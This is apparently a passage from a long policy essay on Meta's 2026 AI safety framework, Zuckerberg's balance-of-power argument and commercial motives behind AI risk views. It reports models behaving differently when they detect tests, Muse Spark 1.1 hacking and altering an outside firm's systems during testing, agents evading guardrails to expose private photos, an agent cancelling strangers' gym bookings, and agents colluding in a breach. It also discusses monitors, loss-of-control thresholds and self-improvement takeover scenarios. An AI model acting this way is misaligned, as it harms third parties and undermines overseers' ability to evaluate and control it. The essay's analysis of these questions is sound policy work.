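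Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests AI models for deception, had already found this problem in the first Muse Spark. It reported the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had ever observed, meaning that the model often recognized it was being tested. Meta investigated and found signs that this awareness had affected the model's behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous abilities or influenced the decision to launch. Most of the awareness appeared in outside evaluations that used public material, which a model may have seen in training. On Meta's internal tests of dangerous abilities, the model almost never mentioned being tested.

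This is reassuring about the launch decision, but Meta acknowledged that behavioral tests cannot rule out that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the entire evaluation look credible. That would be the first of Meta's two loss-of-control outcomes, and Meta would have difficulty detecting it with the tests it uses for that purpose.

### Closed weights and Muse Glimmer

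Wang told Bloomberg that Meta kept Muse Spark closed because the model had triggered high-risk areas early in training, and the biology results support that explanation. Meta had reduced the risk to moderate with refusals and monitoring. An open release would remove those protections, so Meta's own rules gave it reason to keep the weights private.

The framework also improved the tests for open releases. Meta now assumes attackers will retrain an open model, so before publishing one, its staff must train it on dangerous subjects to find out how capable it could become.

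Meta withheld the weights both out of an honest concern about safety and to make money. Bloomberg had reported in December 2025 that Meta was considering a closed model it could sell access to, and the July release of Muse Spark 1.1 gave developers paid access.

Meta continued to release open models. On 10 August 2026, it released Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough to run on a personal computer, and said it would give developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Both decisions broadly fit the conditional openness that Zuckerberg described to senators in 2023.

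### The breach during testing

A few days earlier, Meta had disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another organization's systems during a cybersecurity test. Irregular, a company Meta uses for such tests, had misconfigured the test environment and left the model with internet access. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) reports that Meta did not name the victim and learned of the breach from Irregular. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model had also made changes to the victim's internal systems.

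Irregular attributed the incident to the same environment problem that had affected Anthropic's tests. It said the model had not escaped from a sandbox or done anything sophisticated. Meta promised a full retrospective. LeCun's explanation of the Hugging Face attack, that people had built poor containment, therefore fits this incident at least as well as the idea of a machine seeking freedom.

The incident also exposed a weakness in Meta's rules. Meta had set loss-of-control thresholds for two failures, deceiving an evaluator and disabling a monitor, but the model entered a company's systems without needing to do either. A model rated moderate or lower for loss of control could therefore still enter a company's systems. Containment was still on Meta's list of subjects for further research. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that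 Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, was surprised that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had not been watching their models in real time.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Meta joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing an accord on superintelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An auditor and a board committee could provide the independent check that Meta's framework lacks, if they had the power to delay a release. But the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Meta had refused the EU's code of practice, which would have required it to justify its risk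 decisions to a regulator.

### Did LeCun's departure change Meta's policy?

Part of the change came before LeCun left, when Zuckerberg took a more cautious tone in his July 2025 letter. LeCun was still chief AI scientist, but Wang had already taken charge of Meta's most advanced models. Wang had warned about loss of control over AI before he joined Meta, and the 2026 framework gave him the authority to act on that concern.

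New laws probably explain much of the framework's content. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. The law requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year, tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and protect employees who report dangers. Meta's framework includes versions of all three requirements, and its passage on employee reports uses the law's phrase "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". The framework's definition of loss of control also closely resembles the one in the EU code that Kaplan had rejected, though Meta still had to comply with the law behind that code.

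Stronger models are a better explanation for the closed weights. In 2024, Meta found that Llama 3 gave no significant benefit to people planning attacks, but it could not say the same of Muse Spark. Stronger models explain the new loss-of-control category less well, since Meta rated both Muse models moderate or lower there. However, a company may write rules for models it expects to build later.

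LeCun's exit could have made the change easier, since Meta would have looked odd promising to test for power-seeking while its chief scientist ridiculed the idea. But he did not run the teams that built most of the Llama models, and no published account describes him blocking a safety rule. More likely, his exit and the policy change both followed from Zuckerberg's decision in mid-2025 to pursue superintelligence through LLMs under Wang. That decision left LeCun with less influence and a research program that Meta no longer put first. It also committed Meta to building models powerful enough to need stricter rules.

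## Zuckerberg's argument that a balance of power makes AI safe

Meta's 2026 framework relies on tests and thresholds to catch a dangerous model. Four months after Meta published it, Zuckerberg argued that a balance of power, rather than these measures, would ultimately keep people safe. He previewed the argument in a Wall Street Journal op-ed on 28 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). He made it in full on 10 August in Meta's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone*.

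### The argument of the essay

Zuckerberg reasons roughly as follows:

1. People will be able to use superintelligence within the next few years. AI could gain so much control that at worst it "puts humanity in peril".
2. People's values conflict, so any single superintelligence would have to favor some people over others. It could not be benevolent to everyone.
3. Whoever held the only superintelligence could dominate the rest, whether that was a company, a government or the AI itself. The most dangerous thing labs can do is therefore to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.
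4. People and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check, as they do in democracies and markets.
5. As many people and businesses as possible should therefore have their own agents, each aligned to its user's goals. Several leading labs whose models have different values would add a further check.

In 2017 Zuckerberg called talk of AI doomsday irresponsible, so his later treatment of existential risk as a serious question was a large change. But conflicting values do not show that a single safe system is impossible. People disagree about taxes and schools, but almost all of them want to stay alive, and a system that respected this would avoid the outcome safety researchers fear most. Few of those researchers define alignment as building a benevolent ruler, and Zuckerberg's own plan requires every agent to have the more modest kind of alignment they want.

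Zuckerberg's warning about concentrated power is stronger. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence could do terrible things, and better alignment would only make the machine more obedient. The journalist Casey Newton called such concentration "terrifying" in *Superintelligence is a dragon*, an otherwise scathing column in Platformer. Newton, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, mainly complained that Zuckerberg had turned AI safety into a question of who has the systems, when people could not yet reliably control them.

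Zuckerberg also called it "quite dangerous" for labs to train more advanced models without releasing them, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. Releasing a model narrows a lab's lead but does not remove it, because the lab's staff can already be using the next one.

### Hackers and pathogens

Zuckerberg supports his case with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. Someone with the only superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use theirs to find and fix security flaws first.

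Balancing attackers and defenders is harder than the courtroom comparison suggests, because a cyberattack has no judge who can hold both sides to the same rules and end the dispute. Still, software defenders have an advantage, because a developer can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every user. Zuckerberg expects AI eventually to make most code "verifiably secure", which usually means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. He also notes that Hugging Face used widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities while handling a security incident. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future called Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch", but told Chan and Ortutay he was right about the importance of open-source AI, which can help protect voting systems and public benefits from hackers.

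The years before the code is secure could still be dangerous. Suppose a hospital network has 1,000 flaws, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each unfixed one. If defenders fix 99% of them, 10 are left, and the attacker has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting in. If they fix 99.9%, the chance falls to 10%. Zuckerberg could be right that the code will eventually be secure, even if giving everyone a superhuman hacker at the start led to a wave of break-ins.

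Zuckerberg partly accepts this, since he wants AI companies to help the government secure critical systems early. He also writes that defenders must always have more power and resources than attackers, including more computing power and sometimes better models. Safety would then depend on giving defenders an advantage over everyone else. Many of those defenders work for governments, and he also wants individuals to be able to check government power.

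Zuckerberg barely applies the balance-of-power argument to biology. He admits that there are few precedents and recommends humility. He writes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious trouble with them, perhaps because doing so is less profitable than hacking. If harmful examples emerge, he would adjust the strategy. In the meantime, he wants labs to keep reducing the risk in their models, and governments to restrict dangerous physical materials and approve new treatments faster.

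Controlling materials is a sensible proposal because it works whichever model an attacker uses, including a foreign one. But the record of the past few decades is reassuring only if people lacked motive rather than expertise, which AI could supply. Waiting for harmful examples is also a poor plan for something that spreads, because an outbreak that doubles every three days grows from 100 cases to about 100,000 in a month, and developing a vaccine takes much longer. Newton objected that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle a harm that people cannot fix by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic.

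Zuckerberg's privacy plans make misuse harder to catch. He promises a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what users tell their agents, but he also asks labs to help police identify people who misuse AI. Meta had relied partly on monitoring for persistent misuse to reduce Muse Spark's biological risk. A filter inside the private mode could refuse dangerous requests, but Meta would find it much harder to notice repeated attempts.

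### From trust to alignment

Zuckerberg defines alignment as ensuring that an agent shares its user's goals and values rather than its maker's, within legal and safety limits. He gives a fair example of a company's values getting in a user's way when he complains that one leading model refused to help write a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical.

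He then argues that people will not give sensitive tasks to agents they distrust. He writes that if billions of people are using and scrutinizing personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests".

Use on that scale would reveal some failures that laboratory tests would probably miss. Suppose an agent does something harmful once in a billion actions. A million tests would have a 0.1% chance of catching it, but a billion users who each asked for ten actions a day would, between them, encounter it about ten times a day. Users could then report it, and developers could fix it.

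This works only for failures that users can see and survive. A user can tell that an agent booked the wrong flight, but not whether it slightly favored one airline or whether it would behave well with far more power. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* warns that advertisers could pay to influence a free assistant's recommendations. Billions of people already use products they only partly trust, because the products are convenient or their friends use them.

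Meta's own agent, Muse, shows how people can adopt a product before its makers have solved these problems. Muse, which Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026, can send emails, book travel and sell a car. Katie Paul of Reuters saw internal posts from that week in which employees described serious security flaws. One employee had asked an agent to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and the agent got around its guardrails and exposed someone's private iCloud photos. Another employee called Muse "the third participant" in a three-week honeymoon because it had been so useful.

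A separate system called Sentinel decides whether to allow Muse's proposed actions, block them or ask the user. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start doing so without thinking, so Muse requests approval only for the more sensitive ones (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). That is a reasonable compromise, but it means users supervise only part of what their agents do.

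An agent can also be aligned with its user and harm someone else. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* describes an Australian man who asked his agent to sign him up for gym classes. The agent hacked the reservation system and canceled other people's bookings.

### From competing agents to human control

Zuckerberg would expect other people's agents to stop that one. The gym's agent would secure the reservation system, and the other customers' agents would win back their places. Markets restrain a lot of selfish behavior this way, though they rely on courts and police to enforce the rules.

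People in a market also make different mistakes, but AI agents may all make the same ones. Suppose ten agents check an action, and each has a 10% chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it once in ten billion times. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all ten will miss it one time in ten. Having several labs with different values, as Zuckerberg wants, would help with this, but having billions of people use Meta's agents would not.

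Agents can also cooperate instead of competing, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Even if agents never cooperated, competition between them could push people out of decision-making, as Tegmark warned before the Munk Debate.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked Chan and Ortutay what made Meta think that anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". He pointed out that AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies.

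Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralized AI for decades, shared Zuckerberg's goal but not his plan. In a response quoted by Shimabukuro (2026), he argued that a balance of power among a system's users is different from power over the system. If everyone's superintelligence runs on Meta's computers under Meta's licenses, people have access that Meta can take away. He compared this arrangement to "home ownership in a company town". Open weights partly address this objection because Meta cannot recall them, but this also means Meta cannot withdraw a dangerous model.

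*How AI Fails Us*, a paper published by Harvard's ethics center, offers some scholarly support for Zuckerberg's distrust of central control by arguing for more diverse and decentralized technology. But it also argues that trying to build autonomous machines that surpass people necessarily centralizes decisions, so it supports his goal of spreading power while rejecting superintelligence as a way to achieve it.

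### One hundred times the intelligence per gigawatt

Zuckerberg himself raises the most serious difficulty for his theory. He writes that once AI can improve itself, any lab that does not let it use a substantial amount of computing power to do so will fall behind. A self-improving system might find ways to get 100 times or more intelligence out of each gigawatt. Even with a small fraction of the world's computing power, it could then outweigh everyone else combined and become "the singular superintelligence we fear".

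Suppose a lab uses a share s of the world's computing power for such a system, and its efficiency rises by a factor of m while everyone else's stays the same. Its share of effective computing power is

sm / (sm + 1 − s)

With 2% of the world's computing power and a factor of 100, this is 2 / 2.98, or about 67%.

| Share of the world's computing power | Effective share at 10 times the efficiency | Effective share at 100 times the efficiency |
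|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 33% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 2% | 17% | 67% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |

The factor of 100 is hypothetical, and computing power is not the same as power over people. The lab would also need to keep its discovery secret to keep its advantage. Zuckerberg writes that companies copy innovations within months, and if everyone became 100 times more efficient, the lab's share would return to 2%. The danger therefore depends on what the system could do before others caught up.

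Zuckerberg suggests that several labs might develop self-improving AI at about the same time and check one another, but he doubts that anyone can count on the resulting systems to be benevolent. He mainly proposes that Meta, other labs and cloud companies build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while committing the "significant majority" of it to people's own goals.

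That commitment does not prevent the scenario he fears. Suppose a lab has 10% of the world's computing power and uses 80% of it to serve people. That leaves 2% of the world's total for the self-improving system, the same amount as in the example above. If that system alone becomes 100 times more efficient, it has 67% of all effective computing power, even though the lab has kept its promise.

The plan works better if the lab immediately applies each improvement to the computers that serve people. The self-improving system's share of the world's effective computing power then falls to about 18%, while the computers serving people have 73%. But the lab runs both, so it has about 92% of the total. Goertzel's objection still applies, because users would direct most of that power only for as long as the lab let them. To restore the balance, the lab would have to share its discovery with rivals.

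Nobody outside a lab could easily verify the commitment either. Inspectors could estimate a data center's total computing power from its chips and electricity use, but could not tell from this what the chips were doing. An auditor with access to the lab's internal records could see more, but would still have to decide how to classify work such as training a better coding model, which serves customers and also speeds up AI research. Private modes would also hide some of the work. Zuckerberg proposes no percentage, definition or method of inspection, so Meta could count almost any model it plans to sell as serving people.

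He also writes that labs should watch a self-improving system's objectives carefully, and coordinate and adjust if they see any sign of harmful behavior. He does not think an AI directing its own goals is inherently harmful, as long as people keep most of the power. Wang has sounded less confident that people could keep control over unconstrained self-improvement.

### Early checkpoints and a board vote

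Zuckerberg's main proposal for governments is that labs give them intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, along with engineers to help use them. Officials could then find and fix weaknesses in important systems before the public gets the model. He opposes any policy that would delay American releases "even by a month", because he thinks this could let Chinese labs get ahead. But he accepts that more time for safety may make sense when American labs lead by more than a few months.

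The Trump administration was introducing a voluntary 30-day review of new models, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, and Zuckerberg objected that 30 days was a significant amount of time. Early checkpoints would help the government start testing sooner, but a model can gain dangerous abilities late in training, so officials would still need to test the finished version.

Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement to submit its models for voluntary federal testing, according to a New York Times report based on unnamed sources and relayed in Yeniçağ's *ABD'den Meta'ya yapay zeka baskısı iddiası*. Sabah's *ABD’den Meta’ya denetim baskısı* reported that Meta had told Reuters it would sign one soon.

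Within Meta, Zuckerberg promised to let the independent board of directors approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. He wrote that it was in nobody's interest for him to be the only person making these decisions, and encouraged other labs to do the same. This improves on the April framework, in which Wang approved deployments of the models he was responsible for building. But Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who disagree with him. And the board would review only releases, while a self-improving system could become dangerous inside the company before anyone proposed to release it.

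### Can liability and demand replace a slowdown?

On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Zuckerberg answered in a post on X that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, and can do so by itself. His reasons, according to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*, were that customers will choose agents they can trust, so a lab that neglects alignment will fall behind, and that a lab whose models cause harm will face "significant" liability.

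His example was Muse, which Meta had held back "for several months to focus on safety and security" (quoted in Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Meta did not ask its rivals to wait as well. He also recommended independent evaluators and said Meta had already committed most of its computing power to serving people. Wang supported him the same week but named recursive self-improvement among the greatest risks of losing control, according to Business Today's *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg says AI labs don’t need to slow down*.

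The delay is good evidence that a company will sometimes wait without an agreement. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Paul that Meta had postponed the April launch to make Muse more secure, and that the extra work had let it "hit the minimum bar". But Muse handles its users' emails, payments and health data. Those users would be among the first to suffer from poor security, and demand gives a company a strong reason to protect its own customers.

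It gives a company much less reason to protect everyone else. Economists have studied this problem since Arthur Pigou described it in 1920. When a product harms people who neither make nor buy it, its maker and buyer have too little reason to prevent that harm. The gym agent's user got his classes, but the people who lost theirs were not customers of Meta or anyone else in that transaction. An epidemic would kill people who had never used the model that helped cause it.

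Liability is the standard remedy, because it makes the company pay for harm to others. It works badly for catastrophes, since a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $200 billion can earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model without further testing, but the release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $5 billion, ten times the gain. But the company can lose at most $200 billion, so its expected liability is only $200 million, and the early release still looks profitable.

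Victims must also prove who caused the harm, which is difficult if the attacker used a modified copy of an open model. And liability depends on laws that companies can oppose, as Meta did with the California bill SB 1047. Lawsuits can still be expensive. A few weeks before the post, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, though it admitted no wrongdoing. But that settlement came years after the alleged harm, and compensation would be impossible after extinction.

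Zuckerberg's August essay also makes it harder to believe that each lab can choose its own pace. He wrote that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" and that a lab that holds back from self-improvement will fall behind. If so, a careful lab puts itself at a serious disadvantage by waiting alone, which is the usual reason for wanting an agreement among labs.

But companies that coordinate to slow down may also agree to compete less. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said the same day that people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want exemptions from antitrust law while lobbying for regulation. A government could reduce this problem by setting the limits itself. Newton reported that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, had asked the US government in July to develop a way to slow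 AI progress.

### How the position compares with LeCun's

Zuckerberg and LeCun agree most about the concentration of power. LeCun had also trusted good people's AI to defeat dangerous AI, and Zuckerberg extended this idea into a plan for all of society.

LeCun and Zuckerberg disagree about what makes AI systems safe. LeCun expects engineers to build guardrails that work no matter what a user asks for, and he thinks a machine without a drive to dominate has no reason to seize power. Zuckerberg accepts that a self-improving AI would pursue its own goals, but he trusts that people with enough computing power would contain it. Evidence that AI systems seek power would therefore badly damage LeCun's argument, while Zuckerberg's could still hold. But Zuckerberg's argument would fail if one system got far enough ahead of the rest, and his own figures show how that could happen.

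In the September post, Zuckerberg moved back toward LeCun's view that each lab would hold back on its own when safety required it. He also agreed with Nvidia's Jensen Huang that safety is an engineering problem rather than a legal one, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). In the August essay, by contrast, he had written that no technology could align with everyone's values at once, and that a balance of power would have to keep people safe.

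## Whether commercial interest explains the position

LeCun accused the heads of three companies of warning about AI because the resulting rules would suit their businesses. The same suspicion applies to him and Zuckerberg. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, it profits when AI models are cheap and common, and rules on open weights could make it responsible for what others do with its models. Its leaders therefore had a commercial reason to tell the public that AI would not cause a catastrophe, whether or not they believed it.

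Most of the assumptions about Meta's business behind this charge are correct. It is harder to show that the business shaped what the two men thought, and the evidence differs for each.

### Why an advertising company gives models away

Economists call two products complements when people use them together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. Cheap gasoline helps sell cars. In 2002 the software writer Joel Spolsky used this idea to explain why profitable companies funded free software. IBM, for example, sold consulting, and its customers had more to spend on consultants if their software was free.

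Suppose a bakery expects an ad campaign to bring in $100 of profit before costs. If an AI tool for writing and illustrating the ad costs $30, the bakery will pay at most $70 to show it to people. If the tool costs $5, the bakery will pay up to $95. The AI company receives $25 less per campaign, and the seller of the ad space can gain up to $25.

Meta makes most of its money from advertising. Meta (2026) reported $196.2 billion of advertising revenue for 2025, compared with $2.6 billion from everything else its apps sold, so a 1.4% increase in advertising would have been worth more than all of that other revenue. Zuckerberg wrote openly in his July 2024 essay that giving Llama away did not undercut Meta's income. He had also told Patel that Meta would save billions if outsiders made the models 10% cheaper to run.

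AI also improves the ads themselves. TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* reports that Meta said its AI had contributed to an 8.3% rise in clicks on Facebook ads, and that nine million small businesses were using its AI tools to make ads. PPC Land reported that advertisers were spending at an annual rate of more than $75 billion through Advantage+, which automates the choice of audience, placement and budget. These are Meta's own claims, and the $75 billion includes money advertisers would have spent anyway.

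The economics of complements explains why Meta wants AI to be cheap, but not why Meta should pay to make it cheap. Once other companies publish good models, a bakery can use them to make an inexpensive ad whether or not Meta publishes one too. Giving models away also becomes harder to justify as they cost more to build.

| Period | Revenue | Advertising revenue | Capital expenditures | Capital expenditures as a share of revenue |
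|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $164.5 billion | $160.6 billion | $39.2 billion | 24% |
| 2025 | $201.0 billion | $196.2 billion | $72.2 billion | 36% |
| July to September 2026 | $64.6 billion | $63.1 billion | $34.9 billion | 54% |

Meta's capital expenditures go mostly to data centers and chips, some of which run Facebook and Instagram. In its third-quarter results, Meta (2026) expected these expenditures to reach $135 to $145 billion for the year, nearly double the 2025 figure. Rijo (2026), in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*, put the company's AI commitments at $454.5 billion. In October, Meta announced a plan to sell nearly $100 billion in shares, its first sale since it went public in 2012, according to Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together*. The third-quarter advertising figure comes from Asianet Newsable's *Meta Q3 revenue soars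 26% to $64.6B, net income surges 264%* (2026).

Meta's interest has therefore changed. In 2023 it was convenient for Meta to say that Llama was too weak to be dangerous. A company that needs $100 billion from investors has a reason to say that AI will soon be immensely powerful and that the company can build it safely without slowing down.

### Lobbying and election money

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, more than any other large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Anthropic spent $2.1 million and OpenAI $1.5 million in the same months, a record for each (UA.News, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*). Meta outspent the two combined by more than 60%.

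It is unclear how much of Meta's lobbying concerned AI, because the company also had expensive legal problems in other areas. In October, a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty on Meta for misleading users about privacy, in addition to its August settlement with the states over harm to children. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) had already linked the industry's lobbying earlier that year to its defeats in court. By comparison, the maximum fine under California's AI safety law, SB 53, is $1 million per violation.

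Meta's election spending is more clearly about AI. Its ordinary political action committee gave $663,200 to 148 current members of Congress between 2021 and 2026, split almost evenly between the parties, according to contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc*. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Meta announced a super PAC for California in August 2025 and launched a second, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states in September. Congress had not passed a general AI law and states were writing their own, so Meta wanted legislators who would oppose strict ones.

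*Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that Meta had put $65 million into a network of four super PACs, with $45 million for the national project and $20 million for the California one. In July and August 2026, Meta got $25 million back, leaving $40 million.

AI money was becoming a liability for candidates, so the refund does not show that Meta had come to accept state rules. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found that the industry's super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into closely contested general election races, as the public turned against data centers and worried about jobs. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an In These Times opinion piece, concluded that the technology companies had largely lost. Hindustan Times reported that after Democratic gains in November, some people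 at Meta questioned whether its efforts in Washington had leaned too far toward Republicans.

This spending is strong evidence that Meta wanted to prevent state regulation. It is weaker evidence about what the company's leaders thought of catastrophic risk, since someone who took the danger seriously could still consider fifty different state laws a bad way to manage it.

### Three explanations

At least three explanations could account for what Meta's leaders said:

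- **Interest.** They said what helped the company. They may have done this knowingly, or they may have come to believe it because it was convenient. Public statements would look the same either way.
- **Conviction.** They believed it for reasons that had nothing to do with Meta's profits.
- **Selection.** They were sincere, but they held or kept their positions because their beliefs suited the company. When the company's plans change, it changes its people, and nobody has to change their mind.

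| What happened | Interest | Conviction | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's skepticism predates Llama | Unexpected if open weights were the motive | Expected | Expected |
| LeCun did not change his view after leaving | Expected only if his new company benefits too | Expected | Expected |
| Meta became less open when its strategy changed | Expected | Expected if the models had become more dangerous | Expected if new leaders drove the change |
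| Zuckerberg acknowledged more risk as he pursued superintelligence | Unexpected if denying risk still paid | Expected if the evidence persuaded him | Unexpected, because the leader was the same |
| Executives at other large firms dismissed extinction | Expected if their firms profit from AI | Possible | Expected if large firms favor optimists as leaders |

### LeCun

LeCun helped Zuckerberg argue with Musk about AI in 2014 and published his argument about dominance in 2019, before Meta released the first LLaMA in 2023. The economics of open models therefore cannot have created his view. But he was already working for Facebook in 2014, when Zuckerberg was worried about what lawmakers would think of the company's AI research, so his employer could still have influenced him.

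Yann LeCun's statements that hurt Meta are better evidence of his motives. He publicly called LLMs a dead end while Meta was spending billions on them, and by his own account some colleagues wanted him to stop. Conviction explains both why he dismissed the danger and why he disparaged the product, while commercial interest could explain only the first.

LeCun's consistency since leaving Meta is limited evidence against a commercial motive, because his new company, AMI Labs, gains if investors think LLMs are a dead end. That interest doesn't require him to dismiss extinction, though. In 2023 he said that LLMs would be "intrinsically unsafe" if they could reach human-level intelligence. He could have used that danger to promote AMI Labs's work as a controllable alternative, but in 2026 he told people that he had "zero concerns". He has other reasons to stay consistent. AMI Labs benefits from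 light regulation of research, and a scientist would find it embarrassing to adopt a fear he had ridiculed for a decade.

Meta's commercial interest in LeCun's views probably explains his prominence at the company better than it explains his hiring. Zuckerberg hired him for his work on neural networks, and no published account suggests that they discussed extinction at the time. But Meta wanted to publish its models, so it had strong reason to put a skeptic of catastrophic risk in front of senators and journalists. LeCun lost influence when Meta committed itself to LLMs and superintelligence, and he left without changing his views.

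LeCun most likely meant what he said. Meta's interests explain why he had such a large platform better than they explain his views.

### Zuckerberg

Zuckerberg has never left Meta, so nobody can check whether his views would change if he worked elsewhere. The idea that Meta selects leaders for their views hardly applies to him either, because he controls the company. In October 2026, Meta announced a new class of non-voting shares, partly so that it could raise money while he stayed in charge. But his positions at different times can be compared.

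A wish to avoid regulation does not fully explain Zuckerberg's estimate of the danger. He called doomsday talk irresponsible in 2017, but by 2026 he was writing that AI could put humanity in peril. If he had only wanted to keep lawmakers away, he would have kept to his earlier position. He may have changed his mind because models improved. Admitting the peril was also less damaging to him by then, because he paired it with the claim that superintelligence was near, which helps Meta recruit researchers and raise money.

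Zuckerberg's remedies have followed Meta's plans much more closely. While Meta was giving Llama away, he argued that open weights made AI safer. Once it was building a personal assistant, he argued that safety would come from everyone having one. His August 2026 essay also defended distillation (training one model on another's outputs), which helps a company that is trying to catch up. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising". Any of these arguments could be right, but if Zuckerberg had started from safety alone, he would probably have concluded more often that it required something inconvenient for Meta.

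He sometimes accepted a commercial cost, as when Meta delayed its Muse agent, though the delay mainly protected Meta's own customers. Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed is harder to interpret because it served both safety and profit. A clearer case would be a powerful model that passed Meta's tests for open release but would earn more if kept closed. Muse Glimmer, a small open model, is a poor substitute for such a case because Meta gave up little by publishing it.

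Nadella, Bezos and Huang also played down the danger, but their companies did not depend on giving models away, so open weights cannot be the main reason that the heads of large technology companies are optimistic. The main reason could instead be a wider interest in selling AI, chips or computing power, or the kind of person who rises to run such a company. Yet Musk, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei also sell AI, and all of them have warned about extinction, so a commercial interest does not determine what an executive says.

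### The companies that warn

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sell access to closed models and could gain from rules that burden open ones. But some of their leaders' concern about AI risk, like LeCun's skepticism, predates the commercial interest. Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity before OpenAI existed. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential paper on AI accidents, in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic.

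Altman has been less consistent. He asked for licensing in 2023 and opposed it two years later. His company's growth could explain the reversal, but so could a real change of mind. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is among the donors who gave $125 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state rules, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

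Anthropic has funded the other side. Scripps News reported that it had given half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, a rival group that favors more government oversight. Sledge noted that Anthropic had barred a non-profit in that network from using its donations for elections, but that Amodei had personally given the network $1 million. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a losing candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act as a state legislator.

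LeCun had accused the leaders of both companies of the same scheme, but they were funding opposite sides. Anthropic's spending is consistent with conviction, since the rules it supports would also bind Anthropic, and with commercial interest, since those rules cost it little. Selection of staff by their views may be stronger at Anthropic than it ever was at Meta. People who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic around concern about AI safety, and researchers who find that concern silly are less likely to apply.

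### What a motive can prove

None of this settles whether AI could cause a catastrophe. LeCun's claim that intelligence brings no desire to dominate would be equally true or false whatever Meta paid him, and Russell's reply about the coffee robot doesn't depend on his motives either. Readers can check both arguments for mistakes. Rejecting an argument because of its source is an error called the genetic fallacy.

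A company's motives matter when it reports on its own model, because outsiders usually cannot repeat the tests and have to take its word. An admission that the model is dangerous goes against the company's interest, so it is much stronger evidence than a reassurance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and its maker declares 95% of safe models safe but also 80% of dangerous ones. Declaring this model safe lowers the chance of danger only to about 8.6%, while admitting that it is dangerous raises the chance to about 31%.

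By this reasoning, Meta's statement that it could not rule out a high biological risk from Muse Spark should count for more than its earlier statement that Llama 3.1 posed a low risk. But the admission may not have been against Meta's interest. By April 2026 Meta also wanted to sell access to its models, and a dangerous result gave it a respectable reason to withhold the weights.

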